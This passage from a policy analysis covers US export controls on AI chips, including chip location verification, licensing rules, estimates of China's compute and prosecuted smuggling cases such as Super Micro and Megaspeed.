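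The chip industry's main objections concern feasibility and trust. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review first. The June version partly meets this request by requiring a study of costs and methods within 210 days and tying the later rules to the study's recommendations. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

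Nvidia, a member of the association, seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him they could implement the measures. Foster said that Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. The H100 demonstration supports the claim that the basic technique is feasible, but it does not show whether every chip designer could run secure checks on millions of chips within a year.

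In its cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more staff and $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost to private companies below $214 million a year, but the budget rules exclude the cost of anything a company must do to get or keep an export licence, so the figure largely omits the cost of installing the security mechanisms.

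Nvidia also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its chips. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the company about the security of its products, and Transformer suggests that the proposed tracking law had added to their concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to gain access or control) and argued against adding them. Delay-based location checks require neither, but a buyer who distrusts the US government may doubt that a compulsory firmware update does only what Nvidia says it does.

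If such buyers turned to Huawei, American regulators would no longer be able to monitor their chips at all. The June version allows the Secretary to waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American companies and too many foreign chips are not covered by them. It might also help to build the guarantee processor from open-source designs, as the designers of FlexHEG recommend, so that foreign buyers could examine them for hidden functions. Buyers would still need a way to confirm that the chips they received matched the published designs.

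## Withholding chips through export rules

Inspections and location checks help a government enforce limits on who may have AI chips. These limits come mainly from export law and work only if chips are excludable.

### What excludability means

Economists call a good excludable if people can be prevented from consuming it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains. This is separate from rivalry, which means that one person's use leaves less for others. A film screening is excludable and hardly rivalrous, because a cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket, but an extra viewer takes nothing from the rest of the audience. Fish in the sea are the reverse, since each fish feeds only one buyer but it is hard to keep boats away.

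AI chips are both excludable and rival. Excludability lets a seller refuse a buyer. Rivalry limits the damage when a refusal fails, because a smuggler who obtains one chip gains only that chip's capacity, whereas a thief who obtains one copy of a model's weights can supply everyone.

For compute, excludability means how reliably someone can keep a particular party from possessing or using it. Refusing a sale prevents only possession, so a Chinese company that cannot buy an H100 may still rent one in Malaysia. A working remote lock would prevent use even by the chip's owner.

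Sastry and colleagues point out that whoever holds a chip can refuse other users without anyone's help, because the holder controls its network connection. But a government usually holds few of the chips it wants to control, so it has to give orders to the companies that design, make, sell or rent them. It can exclude a buyer only as far as those companies obey.

Excludability depends on both law and hardware. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and partly because the police pursue thieves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that cars would in effect stop being excludable if the state stopped prosecuting car theft, and that a good can be excludable in one society and not in another. An H100 in Virginia is under the control of its owner and of American courts. Once the chip is in Shenzhen, its new owner can keep American officials away from it as easily as the old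 owner kept out intruders.

### The four tests in an export licence

An export control forbids companies from sending certain goods abroad without a licence. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), American exporters have to establish what the item is, where it is going and who will receive it. They also have to ask what the recipient will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security adds that supporting a weapons project in other ways, such as by financing it, can disqualify a recipient.

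Export rules start with the item being exported. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List that describes goods by their technical specifications, and it covers AI chips based on their TPP and performance density. A new chip that meets the description is controlled from its first day on sale, even if BIS doesn't know it exists.

The rules also depend on the destination, and are strictest for Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS may review an application with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial. BIS made clear in 2023 that it could still approve an application subject to a presumption of denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

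The third test concerns the end user. BIS publishes an Entity List of organisations it considers a threat, and exporters need a licence to send them many items that other buyers can receive without one. A company can sometimes escape the list by reorganising. Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020, reportedly along with some research teams. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed buying American technology.

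BIS tried to make such manoeuvres harder in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. It suspended the change less than two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The last test is the end use. An exporter may need a licence for an otherwise ordinary item if it knows that the buyer will put the item in a Chinese supercomputer. The Congressional Research Service observes that this knowledge requirement limits a company's liability for what happens to its goods, although BIS publishes lists of warning signs that exporters must not ignore.

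### Chips that never enter the United States

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan and can ship them to a third country without passing through the United States. To control these chips, the United States relies on the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to some foreign-made goods because of the technology used to make them.

The version of the rule for AI chips, reproduced by the Bureau of Industry and Security, applies to a chip that meets two conditions. The chip must meet the specifications on the control list. It must also be either the direct product of certain American technology or software, or made in a factory that is itself the product of such technology or has a major piece of equipment that is.

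Suppose a designer in Singapore orders a powerful AI chip from TSMC. If TSMC etches the wafers on a machine built with listed American technology, the chip falls under American law even though every company in the transaction is Asian. TSMC then needs a US licence to send it to China. The rule now covers such chips wherever they are going. The US Bureau of Industry and Security kept this worldwide scope in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. Whether a shipment needs a licence still depends on the buyer and the country.

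TSMC complies with US export rules because it needs American equipment and customers, but Huawei has less to lose by violating them. In May 2025, BIS concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls and warned that using the chips could also break US law, but Chinese companies have continued to install them.

American export controls also do not prohibit sales of AI chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, because those sales are not exports. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur, which is on the Entity List. Suppliers can sell AI chips to Aivres without a licence.

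### From listed companies to a whole country

Until 2022, the United States mostly restricted exports to particular Chinese companies. It added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019 and expanded the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to stop foreign factories from making chips for the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could still grant licences, and between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC.

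In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to any buyer in China. It also restricted the machines used to make them, because buyers who cannot import chips have a reason to make their own. Companies complained that they had too little time to prepare. BIS replied in its October 2023 rule that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

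The October 2023 rule closed the gap that had allowed exports of the A800 and H800. Under the rule, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China would face a presumption of denial even if its data centre was in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries that it considered risky, mostly with a presumption of approval. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List.

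### The worldwide framework

In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy AI chips freely. China, Russia and North Korea were among the countries facing a presumption of denial. Most other countries were in the middle tier, where approved data centres could import chips within limits on total computing power for each company and country.

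This rule used excludability far more ambitiously than a ban on China. It would have let Washington ration compute among friendly countries, and it would have closed many routes to China through third countries. It also required a licensing system for most of the world. After the industry and American partners protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

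The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the text of the Diffusion Rule in its regulations for another eighteen months, which left companies unsure which parts still applied. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. In the notice, BIS states that the rule "has never been enforced", so nobody knows how well a worldwide quota on AI chips would work.

### Exports as a bargaining chip

The Trump administration then changed its policy on China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped sales. In August it approved exports of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service raises two legal problems with this arrangement. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute forbids BIS from charging fees for export licences.

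Trade talks affected other controls too. In May 2025 BIS required licences for selling chip-design software to China. China was also withholding rare-earth magnets that American firms needed, and BIS withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing those exports.

President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump called the payment a tariff.

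In January 2026, BIS turned the announcement into a rule that replaces the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and slower chips (Federal Register, 2026). The conditions include the laboratory tests and the cap on exports at half of US shipments. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

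Under the rule, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China gets case-by-case review if the chips come from the United States, but the same company faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for a data centre in Malaysia.

The 50% cap keeps China behind the United States in any one product, but the number of chips it allows rises with US shipments. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China. An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so those chips would be 500,000 H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei made in 2025. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year.

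### The November 2026 licence requirement

The latest rule tightens restrictions again. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports. An American cloud provider can therefore keep equipping its Malaysian data centre while a local competitor waits for a licence. The rule also restricts renting chips to Chinese companies.

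BIS also threatens import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower standing in the export-control system for countries that tolerate evasion. This gives their governments a reason to enforce US export rules.

According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the Commerce Department was under pressure after news stories alleged that it had ignored chip smuggling. The administration issued the rule as Trump left for a meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, and Reuters noted that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. The department's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

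Congress may soon make some restrictions harder to bargain away. The AI Overwatch Act would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and are a generation older than the extreme ultraviolet machines. On 5 December 2026 McGuire, who favours tighter controls, expected Congress to pass both bills by the end of the year.

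### China's own limits on purchases

American policy sets only an upper limit on legal imports, and the Chinese government can set a lower one. In July 2025 its cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over the security of the H20, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip, just after Washington had allowed its sale again.

ChinaTalk counts no H20 sales to China after April 2025, so the American reversal seems to have had little effect on supply. It also excludes H200 orders because they were unconfirmed and seemed to be stalled in the regulatory process.

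The refusal may have been partly a negotiating position. The Congressional Research Service suggests China could use its stated security concerns to press for technical disclosures and better chips. While China was discouraging H20 purchases, its negotiators were reportedly asking Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory. That memory would help Huawei make more of its own chips, whereas H20s would compete with them.

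### Where China's compute came from

The best public test of the controls is to add up the computing power China has obtained despite them. The table gives ChinaTalk's estimates for each source, in H100-equivalents based on peak arithmetic speed.

| Source | Central estimate | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
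| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The first three rows list the chips inside China, which total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese-designed chips provide half of that computing power, legally imported chips a quarter and smuggled chips a quarter.

Most of the computing power that China imported legally got in because of where BIS had set its limits. By ChinaTalk's figures, about 86% of it came from the A800, H800, H20 and MI308X, which their makers designed or sold to stay within those limits. Nearly half came from the H20 alone. BIS could have prevented these sales by setting the limits differently, and it later restricted all four chips.

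Smuggling is a failure of enforcement. The estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China is the least certain of the figures for chips inside the country, with an upper bound seven times its lower bound.

Washington has little authority over the makers of Chinese-designed chips. Huawei accounts for about 78% of this row, and Alibaba's chip company, T-Head, is second with about 8%. But this supply is not entirely Chinese, because Huawei built many of its chips with TSMC dies and imported memory. This row, too, would be smaller if the United States had enforced its earlier rules better.

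The total may be more reliable than its parts. A second ChinaTalk article independently estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also arrived at roughly 2.8 million. Still, ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within a factor of ten, and its estimate does not subtract chips that have worn out. Some of the compute may also be less useful than the total implies, because Nvidia does not service smuggled chips and outsiders have not thoroughly tested Huawei's performance claims.

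### Comparison with the United States

By ChinaTalk's total, China would have access to about 14% of the world's compute, which Epoch AI estimates at 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 is in the United States. That would be about 14.4 million H100-equivalents if Epoch AI's worldwide and location estimates cover the same chips.

The United States would then have about eight times as much AI compute on its territory as China. The ratio is about 13 to 1 using the lower end of every range for chips inside China, and about 5 to 1 using the upper ends. Including the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad also lowers the ratio to about 5 to 1, although American companies use chips abroad as well.

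This comparison understates China's ability to run finished models, because it counts the H20s by arithmetic speed instead of memory speed.

A ratio of 8 to 1 is a large handicap, but China is far from excluded. Chinese-designed chips alone have, on paper, the computing power of forty-five clusters of 20,000 H100s, and one such cluster could pass the American training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months. Export controls have limited how many large models Chinese companies can train and how many users they can serve, but have not kept China below any training threshold now in law. The controls should work much better against a company or country with no chip industry of its own.

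### Have the controls widened the gap?

Crediting the controls with the American lead requires knowing how many chips China would have bought without them. H20 purchases allow a rough estimate. If Chinese customers had bought as many H100s as they did H20s, they would have gained 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 224,000, and China's domestic stock would be about 3.1 million instead of 1.8 million. This is probably an upper estimate of the effect on those purchases, since H100s cost more and were scarce in 2024.

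Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls also suggest that the controls have an effect. Renting chips in South-East Asia is less convenient than owning them at home, and smuggled chips come without repairs or legal protection. Rented and smuggled chips together make up about half of ChinaTalk's total. Companies would have less reason to use them if Huawei could supply all the chips they wanted.

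But the United States would probably lead even without the controls. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News, capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, with a further 75% increase expected in 2026. Much of that money pays for data centres. Chinese companies would still have had to match this spending to keep up, while competing for the same limited output from TSMC. The controls explain part of the 8 to 1 ratio, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

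### Have they helped Chinese chipmakers?

Critics predicted from the start that the controls would create a market for Chinese chips. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. BIS answered in October 2023 that it shared the concern about controls other countries did not match and was trying to keep its own controls narrow.

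Sales since then fit the prediction. According to ChinaTalk, Huawei began producing its two main AI chips, the 910B and 910C, in early 2024, a few months after BIS banned the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk estimates that China had acquired 1.25 million of the Huawei chips. Cambricon's sales of its main chip more than quadrupled in 2025, when the H20 became unavailable. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that American restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half. Huang had an interest in getting the restrictions lifted, but the decline is what one would expect when a government bans the market leader's best products.

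It is unclear from the sales figures how much of this would have happened without the controls. In 2014, eight years before the broad controls, China adopted a national plan to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service, so Chinese factories were expanding quickly while they could still buy freely. Beijing's advice to avoid the H20 also suggests that China wanted to build its own industry even when it could buy American chips, because a government that only wanted the most compute would have let its companies buy both American and Chinese chips.

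The critics' strongest argument is that export controls help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. A Chinese company that would have bought Nvidia's chips now buys Huawei's, writes software for them and reports their faults, which helps Huawei design better ones. Some American companies and officials conclude that the United States should sell China good chips, though not the best, to keep it dependent. Their opponents reply that China would use the imports to cover its shortage while it built up its own industry.

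The opponents have the stronger argument at present, because Chinese supply is limited more by production than by demand. Huawei needs advanced wafers and memory, and both are scarce in China. An imported H200 would therefore mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip. That could change once SMIC and Chinese memory makers can meet the demand, because each import would then take a sale from a Chinese company.

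Controls on chipmaking equipment avoid part of the dilemma, because they make it harder for Huawei to produce the chips that Chinese buyers have more reason to buy when Washington withholds American ones. American equipment exports to China fell to $4.2 billion in 2024, though this figure excludes sales through third countries and sales by Dutch and Japanese suppliers. China also has an incentive to replace the machines, but doing so takes longer than designing a chip.

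The growth rates suggest that substitution has not yet caught up. If the compute added worldwide each quarter keeps doubling every nine months, each year's production will be about two and a half times the previous year's. Even if Huawei doubled its output in 2026, its share of new compute would fall from about 5% to 4%.

Frequent policy changes may leave Washington with the drawbacks of both selling chips and withholding them. The H20 was legal in 2024, blocked in April 2025 and legal again in August. The H200 was banned until January 2026, and a future administration or Congress could ban it again. A Chinese company planning a data centre for 2028 has good reason to choose a supplier that Washington cannot cut off, even when American chips are available.

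## Smuggling

Export rules can keep a buyer from owning AI chips only if the chips stay with companies allowed to buy them. Smuggling is therefore the main test of whether a government can control who has the chips. In the known cases, most smuggled chips were first sold through ordinary sales, with invoices and delivery addresses, to companies that could lawfully receive them. Those companies then passed the chips on to Chinese buyers without a licence, a practice export officials call diversion.

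### What the court cases have in common

By mid-November 2026 the second Trump administration had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The quantities range from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands, but the methods are similar. A company that looks legitimate places the order and names a false end user. The goods then pass through a third country, usually in South-East Asia, and someone hides or changes their markings before they go on to China.

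In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that the buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that never did any real-estate business. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that the defendants allegedly sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025.

Hao Global, a Houston company, bought 60 H100 circuit boards from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million, according to court documents cited by The Wire China. Each board can hold eight chips, so the order included up to 480. Hao Global's owner told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier flew them from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. The owner made a plea deal, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites it for a total of 1,776 H100s believed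 to have reached China.

In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes that the shipments looked valid when they left, because exports to those countries did not yet require a licence. The November 2026 licence rule for five countries closes that gap, but it would not have helped with Hao Global, whose chips were supposedly staying in the United States.

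Other governments have started to prosecute too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a Taiwanese port, charged nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case involves servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, who co-founded the company, Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The charges described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* are allegations, except where a defendant has admitted them.

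Prosecutors say a South-East Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. They allege most of the servers went to China, including about $510 million worth in roughly three weeks in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same average price, the three-week shipments would have contained about 16,000 chips.

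As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

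In August 2025 the audit counted 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say the machines on show were dummies, non-working copies of servers already in China. At eight chips each, the real servers would have held about 17,000 chips. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection that December, and surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

The auditors counted accurately, but the machines they counted were dummies. Compute is easy to quantify once someone has verified that the machines are real, and a label on a box is not enough to verify that. An inspector could have exposed the dummies by switching a few of them on. A remote location check would also have exposed them, because they had no chip to respond to it.

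Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says "three rogue individuals" got around its compliance process.

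On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, the Chinese businessman Sam Shao, who is also a fugitive. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the scheme partly served Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for servers and used his own companies as a front. One of these companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

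### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed's early history shows how little a buyer had to prove. McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, writes that a newly registered Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed three weeks after the October 2023 rule restricted sales to Chinese companies abroad. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, though it had no customers. Megaspeed ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

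The company then received billions of dollars in financing, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba committed to becoming its main customer. Because the company was Singaporean on paper, sellers shipped it billions of dollars' worth of chips without licences. Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad, so having Alibaba as a customer was not in itself a sign of smuggling.

Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and that Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so are more than a third of the total. Epoch AI thinks most of them were Blackwells and estimates their combined computing power at about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

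The inventory gap is weaker evidence of smuggling than the December indictment. Some of the 50,000 chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not visited, and Epoch AI's model is consistent with anywhere from none to all of them having gone to China. The indictment makes it more likely that some did, but it does not account for the gap.

Megaspeed itself faces no charges and says its business is lawful. Singapore police have found no offence, although investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

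Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified about smuggling to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. Congress was also looking into his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), who led Megaspeed until 2025. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Scribner (2026) reports in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* that the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

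Huang had said for years that Nvidia's chips were not being diverted to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). He now told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into the country. He still believed that Megaspeed had not done so. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025 because, he said, Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" during inspections of its data centres (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). The new indictment came five days after the hearing.

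*‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to a Republican summary of an interview, Huang could not tell House members how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. The gap was probably in Huang's knowledge more than in Nvidia's records, because the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. But those records may be incomplete. Huang told senators that Nvidia could not be held accountable for whom its customers sold to, and McGuire writes that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from those customers after Nvidia stopped supplying it.

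Super Micro, a server maker, says it blocked Megaspeed in February 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). If so, it cut Megaspeed off four months before Nvidia, the chip designer, did.

### Estimating the total

Court cases cover only detected smuggling. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute but roughly a third of China's. It would fill 33 clusters of 20,000 H100s each.

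Epoch AI reached this figure from two directions, by looking at chips leaving lawful supply chains and at chips on sale in China. For the first, it listed the publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the computing power. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody has reported:

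Total smuggled = alleged compute × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI assumes that China received between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. A simplified calculation that takes the midpoint of each range and adds the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also assumes that about 80% of what the sources report is accurate, which lowers the total to roughly 150,000.

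| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation of the diversion cases gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone can produce almost that entire range. Epoch AI also counted Megaspeed and Company-1 as unrelated, but the December indictment raises the possibility that some chips appear in both cases. Leaving Megaspeed out altogether would lower the total by only about 30%.

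The detection rate is also the number with the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured how often chip smugglers get caught. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25% and gives the upper end of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note. It based its choice partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities catch about 25% and 33% of cases. Chip smuggling resembles fraud in that it depends on false documents, and catching one repeat offender can reveal years of earlier shipments.

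For the second approach, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Selling restricted chips isn't illegal there, so sellers advertise and reporters can find them. In mid-2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Sales volumes are much harder to establish, and Epoch AI's estimate for one seller ranges from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year.

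If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year, figures near the middle of both ranges, they would sell 120,000 in total. Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to about 146,000. Epoch AI allowed for much bigger operations from April to July 2025, when Nvidia could not sell the H20 in China. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million.

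The resale approach gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an even wider interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. With ranges this wide, it would be surprising if the two approaches disagreed. Averaging them narrows the interval, which is reasonable if their errors are unrelated. The errors should be mostly unrelated, since one approach relies on a guess about detection and the other on a guess about sales.

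### Comparing the estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had already estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk extended those figures to 2025. Epoch AI's comparison is below. The two-year figures are medians of combined simulations, so they don't equal the sums of the yearly figures.

| Period | Source | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
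| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | Epoch AI | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI estimates 23% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more smuggled computing power, because it assumes that smugglers moved newer models. It estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The Super Micro indictment supports Epoch AI's assumption, since it lists B200s, a Blackwell model, among the diverted chips.

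The similarity of the three estimates would be stronger evidence if they were independent, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

Customs data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records and found $3.2 billion of servers that China had recorded as imports but Malaysia had not recorded as exports. One explanation is that smugglers have a reason to deceive Malaysian officials but little reason to deceive Chinese officials, who are not enforcing American law. At about $31,000 a chip, the average in the Super Micro case, $3.2 billion would buy about 100,000 chips, a little over a fifth of Epoch AI's total. The number would be lower at Chinese resale prices, which can be one and a half to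 two times the manufacturer's price.

Mismatches like this also have innocent causes, because importers often record where goods were made while exporters record where they are going. Some of the servers also may not have contained restricted chips. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but it can't show how much took place.

### Finding a flow and stopping a shipment

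Almost all of this evidence concerns chips that had already been smuggled. Epoch AI says smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept. Invoices, bank transfers, customs entries and messages survive for years, and one arrest can lead investigators to all of them, but to stop a shipment, officials have to know about it during the few days or weeks when they can reach it. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed, so its figures can't be used to estimate the share of shipments that officials stop, and no good public estimate exists.

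The delay matters because buyers can use smuggled chips long before anyone is charged. Prosecutors announced the first Super Micro charges ten months after the alleged three-week burst of shipments in spring 2025. Suppose one buyer had put those 16,000 chips into a single cluster, and they were no faster than H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could have performed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in ten months, which is above the American training threshold. Convicting the smugglers would not undo the training, although it might deter others.

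Officials also had ways to act earlier without proving a crime. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police in June 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang. BIS could have put Megaspeed on the Entity List or sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Nvidia said in November 2026 that BIS had done neither and that its own block was voluntary.

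Megaspeed knew about the investigation after the June 2025 visit, so the risk of alerting it was a weak reason for investigators to hold back. A letter to Nvidia would have covered only Nvidia's sales, whereas an Entity List entry would have bound every supplier subject to American law.

BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 its budget for all its activities worldwide was about $191 million, and it had only one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. The servers that allegedly went to China in those three weeks of 2025 were worth more than two and a half times the bureau's annual budget. In February 2026 its head of enforcement, David Peters, told a House committee that the bureau was stepping up its work against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

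With so few officers, BIS relies on sellers to check their customers. McGuire calls the Megaspeed affair a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and an example of the risk of outsourcing enforcement to private companies. Those companies lose revenue when they refuse a buyer. Their checks can also fail. The size of one $120 million order for a Chinese appliance maker triggered a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI lists the 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

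### Are the chips or the enforcers to blame?

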